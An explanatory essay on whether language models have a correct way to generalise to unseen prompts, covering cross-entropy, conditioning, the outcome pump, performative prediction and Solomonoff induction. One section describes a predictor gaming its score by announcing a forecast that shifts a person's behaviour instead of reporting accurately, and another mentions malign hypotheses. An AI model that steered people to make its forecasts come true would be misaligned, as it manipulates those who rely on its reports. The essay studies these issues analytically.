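# Whether there is a correct way for language models to generalise, and whether training can produce it

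## What training settles and what it leaves open

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large collection of existing writing, and people then use it on prompts that the collection does not contain. In July 2022 Johannes Treutlein, then working under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger in a research training programme, wrote that there is intuitively a right way for a model to generalise to such prompts. His example was a new blog post by Paul Christiano, who has published a great deal on AI alignment. Some subjects, arguments and phrases are plausible in such a post and others are not, so there seems to be a reasonable probability distribution over what it would look like. Treutlein thought this might hold even for a Christiano post written five years later, which he considered a more outlandish case.

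The question mattered to him because he was asking whether researchers could safely use a more capable model to draft new alignment research, which consists almost entirely of prompts nobody has written before. But he had two doubts about the intuition. The first was that a prior over possible worlds (he suggested the one implied by the "outcome pump", a hypothetical device of Eliezer Yudkowsky's) does not by itself give a distribution over text. Each possible 2027 would contain Christiano's drafts, the published post, quotations from it and perhaps a parody, and someone would still have to determine which of these the model's output should match. The second was that a model might never learn such a prior from its corpus alone. How serious this second doubt is depends on what the training objective measures.

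### How a model is scored

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the joint distribution over text (the probability of every possible passage) determines all the next-token probabilities, and vice versa. A system that produces one token at a time is therefore still a model of whole documents, and a question about a future blog post is a question about that joint distribution.

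At each position in the corpus, the training procedure computes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average of these numbers is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network's parameters to lower it. If p is the true distribution and q the model's, the cross-entropy is −Σ p(x) log q(x). With base-2 logarithms it is measured in bits, and *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives its standard interpretation as the expected number of bits needed to encode events from p using the code that would be optimal for q. Some of those bits are unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x)), which is zero only when q equals p.

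Take a context that "Monday" follows three times in four and "Friday" the rest of the time, and compare three models on it.

| Probability on "Monday" | Probability on "Friday" | Cross-entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.136 | 0.325 |

The model in the last row gives the correct word the higher probability and still scores worse than the one that splits its probability evenly, because its loss is more than four bits each time "Friday" appears. A model that gave "Monday" all the probability would have infinite loss. So the loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

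The table takes p as known, but developers never know it. They have only the corpus, which they treat as a sample from some wider training distribution. Aboulalaâ distinguishes the corpus from that distribution. The distinction matters because a model that copied the corpus frequencies exactly would have the best possible score on the corpus but would give zero probability to every passage outside it. Minimising the loss on the corpus brings the model close to the corpus by construction, but that loss does not measure how close the model is to the wider distribution.

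### Prompts as conditions

Using a model on a prompt amounts to conditioning, which means restricting a distribution to the cases in which some observation holds. Here the observation is that a text begins with the prompt:

P(continuation | prompt) = P(prompt followed by continuation) / P(prompt)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any distribution over text gives a distribution over completions for every prefix with a probability above zero. This completion distribution describes how documents that open with the prefix continue, and in what proportions. For a prefix with probability zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the training distribution does not define a distribution over completions. The model still produces one, because its last computational step gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability. It therefore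 returns a well-formed answer to any prompt, and the form of the answer does not show whether the training distribution defined anything for it to match.

Conditioning produces a distribution over continuations, which can look quite unlike the single most likely one. Treutlein illustrated this with a pair of dice. Seven is the most likely sum on every throw, so the most likely record of ten throws is ten sevens in a row, yet the chance of that is only about one in 60 million. He also gave an example with text. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to open an honest news article or a piece of fiction, and there is only one plausible story but a great many plausible articles. The single most likely text is then the story, so a model that always returned the most likely text would never write the news, even though news follows the prompt half the time. If there is a right answer for a new Christiano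 post, then, it is a distribution over posts, and one sample that differed from what Christiano went on to publish would not by itself show that the model was wrong.

One can check a model's calibration, the agreement between its stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why prediction training tends to produce calibration. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where it had 70% confidence, shifting some probability away from its favoured answers would lower its loss, and they conjecture that training usually makes such easy improvements. They sampled many answers to each question from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets, and grouped the answers by meaning. Models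 trained only on prediction were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

This is good evidence about trivia and school mathematics, where there are thousands of questions with known answers. It applies poorly to a prompt involving a post from five years in the future, because calibration is measured over a set of questions, and that prompt has no set of outcomes to count. Calibration is also a weaker property than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that knows nothing about the language and gives every string equal probability passes the calibration test in their analysis perfectly.

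### Where inductive bias takes over

Low loss is evidence that a model will predict new text of a familiar kind well. Treutlein pointed out that most training at the time used each document only once, so developers were measuring loss on text the model had not yet seen, and the loss was still low. He reasoned that a model can presumably learn the training distribution well on average, even though in theory no finite corpus determines it. A Christiano post from the month after the corpus ends is probably similar enough to the training text for this to apply.

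A low loss limits a model's errors only on average. The total KL divergence is the sum of the model's divergences at each context, weighted by how often the context occurs. Suppose a model is within δ of the lowest attainable loss, which is the notion of near-optimality in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026). Its total divergence is then at most δ, and its divergence at a context of frequency f is at most δ/f. Let δ be a hundredth of a bit. For an opening that one document in ten shares, the bound is a tenth of a bit, which is a strict limit. For an opening that occurs once in a million documents, it is ten thousand bits, which rules out nothing of interest. At frequency zero there is no bound, so a low loss provably does not determine the model's behaviour there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) likewise starts from the premise that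 someone who knows only that developers trained a model on prediction must allow for arbitrary behaviour away from the training distribution.

Models can get rare facts wrong even on familiar topics. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, we should expect a model trained only on prediction to give false birthdays at least a fifth of the time. Each of those people has a birthday, but the corpus fails to convey it, so the only question is whether a model could learn it. A prompt for a Christiano post from 2027 also raises the question of whether a correct distribution exists, because no such post existed in any form in 2022.

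When several solutions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one a model learns. This is the learning method's inductive bias. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the problem in image recognition. Photographs of birds mostly show natural backgrounds, and photographs of cars mostly show cities. A classifier can therefore label nearly all of them correctly from either the object or the background, and the two methods give different answers only for images such as a bird in a street. If the object and the background predict the label about equally well in the training data, more of the same data cannot settle which one the classifier should use.

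Dated text has the same structure. In ordinary posts, the date in the heading is the date of writing. A model could treat every date that way, or it could treat a date later than any in its corpus as a sign that the writer is pretending. Ordinary posts fit both rules equally well. Treutlein acknowledged that when a date is only part of the prompt, nothing in the prompt distinguishes a text written in 2030 from one written today and dated 2030.

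In the language of probability, inductive bias takes the form of a prior, the probabilities that hypotheses or possible worlds have before the evidence in question comes in. By Bayes' rule, for two hypotheses A and B,

P(A | corpus) / P(B | corpus) = [P(corpus | A) / P(corpus | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If A and B give the corpus the same probability, the first factor on the right is 1, and training leaves the odds unchanged. The prior also affects what a prompt implies, and so which continuations are sensible. Hubinger and colleagues imagine prompting a model with the observation that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to be near his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area would have to favour some other cause, perhaps an earthquake.

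A neural network's prior comes from its architecture and training procedure. Aboulalaâ describes one part of it. The network compresses each context into a vector and gives contexts with similar continuations nearby vectors, so a pattern observed in one context carries over to others that the corpus never contained. How the model extrapolates therefore depends largely on which contexts end up near each other. Nothing guarantees that this matches anyone's idea of correct extrapolation, and Treutlein concluded that choosing the inductive bias is part of specifying what one wants from the model. A year earlier, Finnveden's *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum* (2021) had made the underlying point that internet text covers only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so "optimal prediction" has no meaning until someone defines a hypothetical process that would generate far more text.

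### Base models and the models people use

So far this section has discussed base models, which are trained only to predict text. Treutlein would have added training on alignment writing, but with the same predictive objective. Most models in use in 2026 have also gone through post-training, in which developers use examples or rewards to turn a base model into an assistant or agent. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes prediction training as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant.

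Reinforcement learning rewards text that people or automated checks rate highly, so a model's outputs need not follow the proportions in its training corpus. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke the calibration they had measured in base models, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training can damage calibration even while accuracy improves. A chatbot's answer to a prompt about 2031 is therefore only indirect evidence of what its base model learned to predict.

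### Four views

There are four main views about the right answer to an unfamiliar prompt. The first is that the prompt is evidence about how things are or will be, and the correct continuation is whatever text the world would then contain. The second is that no continuation is correct until someone has chosen a prior, and that different reasonable priors give different answers. The third is that a trained model only continues its corpus, so it continues a prompt dated five years ahead with the kind of text that people already write under such dates. Finally, some researchers accept that some ways of extrapolating are better than others but expect a network's own prior to get it wrong. They propose replacing that prior with one closer to how people would generalise if they had absorbed all the data.

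## The view that the world fixes a right answer

The strongest reason to think that a right answer exists is that the state of the world and the way developers collect text determine how likely each continuation of a prompt is. What Christiano writes in a post depends on whether he has finished a piece of work, disagrees with someone, or keeps getting the same question from readers. Whether the post then reaches a corpus depends on further facts, such as whether the site permits scraping and whether the developers' filter keeps pages of that kind. Someone who put a 50% chance on his next post being a soup recipe would be making a mistake about the world, and we could see this without consulting a training corpus. The same reasoning applies to strange prompts, because a strange prompt is just an unlikely thing to have observed.

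Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable model must represent an author's environment as well as the author, because human behaviour is not well defined without an environment and what people write depends heavily on theirs. To predict a paragraph by Christiano, for example, a model needs some information about what he has been reading and what his colleagues have found. They expect such a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and remote parts of the world coarsely, since additional detail about the world brings diminishing improvements in token prediction.

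### The outcome pump

Treutlein's candidate for a prior over worlds was the distribution that an outcome pump would produce. This device, from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), contains a small time machine connected to sensors. It keeps resetting time until an outcome specified by the user occurs. A user who specifies heads and flips a coin will see heads. The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. In Yudkowsky's example, the machine resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, which changes the odds from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails.

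To see where these odds come from, write r(w) for the probability of a reset after history w. A history survives a run if it happens and the machine does not reset it, so the history that finally stands has probability

P_pump(w) = P(w) × (1 − r(w)) / Σ_v P(v) × (1 − r(v))

where the sum runs over all possible histories v. Heads has weight 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and tails has weight 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, which is 99 times as much. Now let r be 0 for every history that meets some condition and 1 for every other. The pump then removes the histories that fail the condition and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, which is ordinary conditioning. For the five-year case, one would set the pump in July 2022 to reset unless a Christiano post appears in 2027. If he is more likely to post in 2027 as a working researcher than as a retired one, the pump will produce the first kind of world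 more often, in exactly that proportion.

This definition is attractive because its probabilities come from physics and the actual state of the world in 2022, not from anyone's opinions. But the pump only reruns the future. If Christiano published a post the month after the corpus ended, that post has one text, and rerunning the future gives no distribution over its contents. The uncertainty comes from a reader's ignorance of the present, and describing it requires a prior over ways the present might be. Oddly, the pump therefore works better for the outlandish case than for the ordinary one. In both cases, a language model has only a corpus and not the state of the world, so applying the definition to a model again requires choosing a prior.

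Using the pump as a prior for text is Treutlein's idea. Yudkowsky used it to illustrate how much information it takes to specify what people value. In his story, someone in a wheelchair uses the pump to get their mother out of a burning building and defines the outcome by her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the story as a claim about what AI systems cannot predict.

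That use still carries a risk that the story illustrates. Conditioning on a page with Christiano's name and the date 2027 gives every kind of world that contains such a page, including hoaxes, each in proportion to its probability. Yudkowsky also stipulates that the machine breaks down if the outcome is too unlikely. If it breaks once in a million runs and the outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance per run, the breakdown comes first about 999 times in a thousand. Likewise, if the straightforward explanation of a prompt's text is rare enough, a peculiar explanation that is less rare outweighs it.

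Jose (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, describes a text model as an outcome pump weighted by how likely each world is from our current position. Asked for a lot of paperclips, such a model should describe a person buying them in a shop, because that is the most likely way to get them. Jose also asks whether the distribution underlying text might differ fundamentally from the distribution over worlds. He doubts that the difference would matter much in practice, because he does not expect alignment research to differ in kind from the mathematics problems that models could already solve. He may be right about usefulness, but we still need a rule that leads from worlds to text to determine which continuation is correct.

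### From worlds to text

Hubinger and colleagues take their rule from a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" that Christiano co-wrote, in which a model learns to predict what a camera in a diamond vault will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen displaying a diamond in front of the lens. A perfect predictor would still predict footage of a diamond, because its task is to predict what the camera records, not what is in the vault.

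Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" for the whole procedure that turns the world into training text. People write, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape it, filter it and cut it into tokens. They picture a model that holds a set of hidden states, each representing some aspect of the world, and a description of how the camera produces text from those states. When the model receives a prompt, it treats the prompt as camera output and infers which states probably produced it. This inference can also go from later events to earlier states. If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we should conclude that the treasure is already there.

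The right continuation is then a weighted average over worlds:

P(text | prompt) = Σ_w P(w | prompt) × P(text | prompt, w)

The first factor is the probability of world w given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to P(w) × P(prompt | w), the world's prior probability times the probability that the camera would pick up the prompt in that world. The second factor is the probability that, in world w, the collected text continues in the way we are asking about.

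Suppose a prompt gives Christiano's name and the opening line of a new post, which says that several people have asked for his view. The post might be about research methods, forecasts of AI progress, or news of his organisation. He spent the past month either on a research project, with prior probability 0.6, or in a public argument about the pace of AI, with prior probability 0.4. The opening line has a 10% chance of appearing if he was doing research and a 30% chance if he was arguing (all these numbers are invented). Multiplying each prior by the chance of the opening line gives weights of 0.06 and 0.12, so after the prompt the probability is 1/3 that he was doing research and 2/3 that he was arguing. The example assumes for now that the camera keeps exactly one copy of each post.

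| World | Probability after the prompt | Research methods | Forecasts | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research project | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Public argument | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Without the opening line, the average would have been 0.50 for research methods and 0.34 for forecasts. The line changes the answer by changing how likely we are to be in each world.

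The arithmetic is the same for the post from five years on, but the possible worlds are different, and the numbers are again invented. Suppose that in 2022 we give a probability of 0.5 to Christiano still being a researcher who blogs in 2027, 0.3 to his having moved into policy work and blogging less, and 0.2 to his having stopped blogging, in which case any page under his name is by someone pretending to be him. Suppose also that the chance of the camera picking up a 2027 page under his name is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.05 in these three worlds. The last topic is now a subject that nobody had named in 2022, instead of news.

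| World in 2027 | Probability after the prompt | Research methods known in 2022 | Forecasts | Subject unnamed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still a researcher | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| In policy work | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Stopped; page is a pretence | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The formula still applies over five years, but its inputs become much harder to supply. About half the probability is now in a column that nobody in 2022 could have turned into sentences without first working out what the subject was. That alone does not count against there being a right answer, since a question can have an answer that nobody can find.

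A prompt can condition a model only on what could be observed, which Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional. We can condition on a camera showing a diamond, but not on there being one. Likewise, we can condition on a text containing the words "New York Times", which is weaker than conditioning on the newspaper having published it. When they gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is roughly what one would find in a real article with that title. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming the research organisation that Christiano founded, the model wrote the introduction to a report claiming a full solution. Naming a source changed the kind of document the model produced, but this is one sample per prompt from a model that had already been through post-training. As they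 also point out, the second document only claims to solve the problem.

### The camera has to be chosen

Treutlein worried that a possible 2027 contains drafts, quotations and parodies as well as the published post. Specifying a camera resolves this, because each text is then weighted by how often the collection procedure picks it up. Different cameras give different answers even when the beliefs about Christiano and the world are the same, and the second table shows how much the answers differ. If collection stopped for good in 2022, every page headed 2027 is a pretence, so only the row for pretences applies and the answer is 0.60, 0.40 and 0. If collection continues, the subject with no name yet gets 0.51.

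One might reply that the real camera is the right one, and that developers did stop collecting data on some date. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model would have reason to be unsure about this date, since developers might train it on data up to 2021 and later fine-tune it on data from 2022. How existing models treat future dates is a question for experiment. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a model that is uncertain about its camera and considers any process that could have produced its data. Such a model might assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation whose operators will alter what happens next. The actual scrape and the simulated one agree on all past text, so the model cannot use that text to work out which camera it has.

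The view also doesn't match how people use models. A prompt for a 2027 post exists because a researcher typed it, so taken literally, it is evidence about the researcher. Hubinger and colleagues avoid this by treating a prompt as though it had come through the camera, so that the model samples from a counterfactual world in which those tokens entered the training set. This convention is sensible, but people have to choose it. Once they have fixed the camera, the world may determine what text follows.

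### What the probabilities are for

A language model's probabilities could represent more than one thing. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to distinguish three distributions that researchers often conflate. The completion distribution matches how people continue a text about a coin toss, including any tendency to write "heads" more often than the coin lands heads. The event distribution matches the coin's actual chances of landing heads or tails. The response distribution is what we should want from a system that has to guess an unseen toss. If the coin favours heads even slightly, the most accurate policy is to guess heads every time.

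The probability of a completion matches the probability of the event it describes when the writer saw the outcome and always reports it faithfully. Ordinary writing rarely meets this condition. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. The gap between the two probabilities can matter more on contested questions. If 10% of people say the earth is flat, a model that matches what people say will assert it, perhaps confidently, in about 10% of its answers.

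The blog post example changes if the camera keeps every copy of a post instead of just one. Suppose that other sites repost each post about forecasts three times and never repost the others. Half of the possible posts are about forecasts, so the event distribution gives that topic 0.50. The camera collects four copies of each of those posts and one copy of each of the others, so the completion distribution gives the topic 0.80. A system that must name one topic, and is judged by how often it is right, should name forecasts with probability 1. All three numbers follow from the same facts about the world, and each is correct for a different purpose. Treutlein's phrase, a distribution over what a new post would look like, seems closest to the event distribution, with publication as the event. Cross-entropy training on the raw corpus moves a model towards the completion distribution. Removing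 duplicates would make the two distributions match in this example, but it would not correct for things that writers never mention.

Wagner and Abend use the distinction to argue that poor calibration in instruction-tuned models is unsurprising, since a system that always gives its best guess should not spread its answers in proportion to its confidence. They acknowledge that their assumption of a persistent distribution behind the text is probably an oversimplification, because language changes. The assumption matters little for predicting a post written next month, but most of what we want to know about text from 2027 depends on it.

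Another candidate for the right answer is the truth of what a text asserts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) builds this target into the training data. It is part of the Scientist AI programme, which aims to build predictors with no goals of their own. The dataset labels verified measurements, proofs and program runs as factual observations, and treats most other writing as communication acts of the form "source S asserted claim X". Whether X is true becomes a hidden variable that may help explain why S asserted it, and the system should output the probability of X given all the data. Such a system would treat a Christiano post as evidence about its subject, and would mainly estimate how likely his claims are to be true rather than predict the next post.

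### When the prediction changes the outcome

So far the model has had no part in producing the text it predicts. In Treutlein's plan, researchers would publish what the model wrote and train later versions on it, so the text to be predicted would depend partly on the predictions. He illustrated the problem with a training loop in which a model predicts a number n and then takes a training step towards n + 1. If it predicts 7, the target becomes 8, and once it predicts 8, the target becomes 9, so no prediction is ever correct. In a simpler loop, the model trains on its own output unchanged. Every output is then correct, and the model may become confident in one of them for reasons unrelated to the world. In a third loop, the target is the last digit of n + 1, and the model may cycle through the digits without settling on one.

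If answers can be distributions, the third loop has a self-consistent answer. When the model gives each of the ten digits probability 1/10, adding one to every digit leaves the distribution unchanged, and no other distribution has this property. The original loop still has no self-consistent answer, because all whole numbers would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. So depending on how output feeds back into text, there may be no self-consistent answer, exactly one, or many.

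Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, call a prediction a fixed point if it is accurate given that it has been made. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the idea to economists of the 1950s, who used a theorem of Brouwer's to show that correct public predictions can exist. A harder problem is that there are often several. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle, a system that only answers questions, how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will see the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, they stay away and 0.1 is correct; if it announces 0.9, they invest and 0.9 is correct. An announcement of 0.8 would also be correct, but only precariously. The facts about the startup don't determine which of these numbers the oracle should give, so by giving any of them it makes a decision about the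 founder's future.

Rewarding accuracy is not a safe way to make that decision. Treutlein and Hudson's *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* (2022) shows that a system with the best expected score does not always report a fixed point. Suppose Christiano reads the model's forecasts, and when the model announces probability p that he will write about AI progress, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate announcement is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 1 bit. If the model announces 0.95, the true probability becomes 0.86. That forecast is inaccurate, but its expected loss is only 0.67 bits because it has made his behaviour more predictable. Ordinary pretraining does not directly reward this, since the model is scored on text that people have already written. Hubinger and colleagues observe that, for the same reason, the data contain no case that would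 teach a model either to allow for its own influence or to ignore it.

Treutlein replied by putting models into ordered groups. Models in group 0 train only on human writing, and models in each later group train only on output from earlier groups. If human text gives 7 in the counting example, a group 1 model has the target 8 and a group 2 model has the target 9. The target still rises with each group, but every model has exactly one, fixed before its training begins. The same holds if a model reasons about the models that produced its data, and about the models that produced theirs, because the chain ends at human writers.

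This works for the training distribution. It works less well for a prompt about the future, because the world of 2027 may contain text that people wrote after reading the model's output, and no ordering of past data removes that loop. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein (2023) consider a model that replaces every reference to its own predictions with a fixed prior over them, or with the output of a simpler oracle. The answer is then unique, but someone has to choose the prior or oracle. They also consider asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. But if two companies each have such an oracle, each oracle ignores its own influence while allowing for the other's, and the pair can still end up at a fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that one would probably have to condition on a world with no powerful AI, which a realistic 2027 is unlikely to be.

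Heitzig objects to the hypothetical question because, once the founder has read the answer, "assuming I never learn this" is false and the answer describes a world she is not in. He proposes that the oracle report the smallest set of probabilities that contains exactly the values that could result when people act on some part of the set. For simple questions, and under a mild condition on how people react, this set is an interval whose endpoints are the probability that would hold if the oracle declined to answer and the fixed point reached by asking again and again. If the startup's chance without any answer is 0.5, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.5. It leaves out the fixed point at 0.9, whereas a variant that had to include every fixed point would stretch at least from 0.1 to 0.9.

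The set is unique and nobody has to pick a number, so the view still holds for forecasts, though the answer is vaguer. Heitzig extends the construction from single probabilities to whole distributions, which in principle would cover blog posts. But he notes that set-valued forecasts are hard to elicit with proper scoring rules, the family that includes cross-entropy. And a language model writing the post must draw one text from one distribution, so somebody or something still has to choose a distribution from the set.

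## The view that the right answer depends on a prior

The tables in the previous section started from invented probabilities, such as 0.6 that Christiano had spent the past month on research and 0.4 that he had spent it in a public argument. Someone who started from 0.3 and 0.7 would, by the same arithmetic, give a post about forecasts a probability of about 0.63 instead of 0.50. More facts about Christiano would bring the two people's estimates closer, but each person would also need a prior to interpret those facts. On the view that the right answer depends on a prior, this regress never ends. A corpus rules out extrapolations that fit it badly, but many others always remain, and the corpus gives no basis for choosing among them.

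### Green, grue and dated text

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument for this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2030, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. A grue thing doesn't have to change colour. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue both fit these observations, but the first predicts that an emerald first dug up in 2031 will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

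Goodman argued that which hypothesis looks simpler depends on the vocabulary we start with, so "grue" is not artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced the word "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so to them "green" would be the word that mentions a date. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This favours "green" because of the history of human language, not because of anything about emeralds.

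The dated headings discussed earlier are a less contrived example of the problem. A corpus collected in 2022 contains some texts with later dates, mostly fiction, and all of these dates are pretences. They fit both the rule that any date after 2022 is a pretence and the rule that any date after the day of collection is a pretence. The rules disagree about a page dated 2027 and collected in 2028. Almost everyone would choose the second rule, because it treats 2027 like any other year. But this assumes that years after 2022 are like earlier ones, which no text collected by 2022 can test.

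### Averaging over every possible world

David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) turned this kind of worry into theorems, now called the no-free-lunch theorems. For example, suppose five posts have dates in their headings, and each date is either honest or a pretence. A learner has seen three of the posts, all honest, and has to classify the other two, for which there are four possible combinations. A learner that predicts "honest" for both gets two right in one case, one right in two cases, and none right in the remaining case. A learner that predicts "pretence" for both gets the same scores in a different order. Averaged over the four cases, every learner gets one post right.

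Wolpert's general result applies to loss functions that, roughly speaking, count errors, and only to inputs outside the training data. For any two algorithms, there are "as many" targets on which the first does better as targets on which the second does, with each win weighted by its size. A later chapter, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), describes two scientists with the same list of learning algorithms. One uses cross-validation, holding back part of the data and choosing the algorithm that predicts it best, while the other chooses the algorithm that predicts it worst. Averaged over all targets, they do equally well on new cases.

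These averages give every possible assignment of labels the same weight, which is a very strong assumption. It makes each unseen label a fair coin toss, so the labels already seen carry no information about it. If we score the learners with cross-entropy, which falls outside Wolpert's condition on the loss, the best language model under this assumption is, strangely, one that has learned nothing. It gives each label probability 0.5 and has an expected loss of 1 bit per unseen post. A model that has learned from the three honest posts and gives "honest" probability 0.9 has an expected loss of about 1.74 bits.

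The usual reply to the theorems is that the real world is not a uniform draw from all possible problems. This is correct, and Wolpert agrees. He uses the uniform distribution to prove theorems, without recommending that anyone believe it. But he points out that non-uniformity alone does not tell us which algorithm to use. In the related setting where an algorithm searches for good solutions, he also proves that if one algorithm does better than another on some set of distributions over problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. Performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the distribution we face, so anyone defending a way of extrapolating has to say something about that distribution.

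For familiar text, the low loss of language models on unseen documents is some evidence of a good match. Wolpert remarks that scientists argue about almost every explicit prior, such as a preference for smooth functions, but not about the one implicit in judging methods on hidden test data. But tests run in 2022 give much weaker evidence of a good match for a post from 2027, because the hidden test data, like the training data, came from 2022 or earlier.

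The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tries to get around the no-free-lunch theorems with "meta-induction", which means following whichever prediction methods have done best so far. Wolpert accepts in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) that this has real advantages. The theorems compare the average performance of individual algorithms, which leaves room for "free lunches" that depend on how the errors of different algorithms are correlated, and meta-induction is one of these. Over a long run of predictions, it is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best method available to it. But it needs a running score of each method's predictions, and someone in 2022 who asks a model for a post from 2027 can't score the answer before using it.

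The other, more modest attempt is Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2022). They argue that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as a rule that works from data alone, so any bias has to be built into the rule and needs its own justification. They think we should instead understand many standard algorithms as procedures that take both data and a model, which is a set of assumptions about the problem. We can then show that an algorithm is good relative to whatever model its user supplies. This defends learning theory against the theorems, and it fits the view that the right answer depends on a prior almost exactly, because it implies that there is a correct way to extrapolate once somebody has supplied the assumptions.

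### Weighting worlds by the length of their programs

Solomonoff induction is the most ambitious attempt to supply them once and for all. Ray Solomonoff, who invented it, attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, John McCarthy suggested there that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input from which a given machine computes a desired output. Solomonoff said that the problem of continuing a sequence did not seem to fit this description. McCarthy wondered whether people would accept a machine's further output as a reasonable extrapolation if the machine had first produced the known part of the sequence.

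The difficulty is that many machines produce the known part and then carry on differently. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, dealt with this by using all of them and giving each a weight. He took a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and assigned probabilities to sequences according to the lengths of the inputs that produce them. In the form that is now standard, the prior probability of a text x is

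M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where the sum runs over every program p that makes the machine's output begin with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The sum leaves out programs that only add further bits to a program it already contains. A LessWrong reference entry by Alex_Altair (2022) explains the weights. If we choose the machine's input by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance that it begins with a particular program of length ℓ is 2^(−ℓ). A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore has about a thousandth of its weight. To predict, we condition M on the text so far.

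That text could be the whole corpus followed by a prompt. The formula would then give a definite distribution over the rest of the post, without anyone having to list the possible worlds by hand. Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, since that would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. It could still be the right answer, because an answer can exist without being computable.

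The more serious difficulty is that the formula depends on which universal machine we use. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program for the rule "dates later than collection are pretences" has 100 bits, and the shortest program for "dates after 2022 are pretences" has 110. If these two programs dominate, the odds are 2^10, or about a thousand to one, in favour of the rule about collection. On another machine, whose basic instructions happen to suit the rule about 2022, the lengths might be 115 and 95. The odds are then about a million to one the other way. This is Goodman's point about vocabulary again, with a machine in place of a language. (Some researchers also worry that malign hypotheses would take up much of the weight on any machine.)

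Solomonoff already discussed in his 1964 paper how far the method is independent of the machine. The dependence is limited because one universal machine can run another's programs once it has an interpreter for them. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the shortest program for a text is at most 1,000 bits longer on the first machine than on the second, however long the text is. Using the first machine instead of the second then adds at most about 1,000 bits to the total prediction loss. That is a billionth of a bit per token over a corpus of a trillion tokens, so the choice of machine hardly matters for predicting the corpus.

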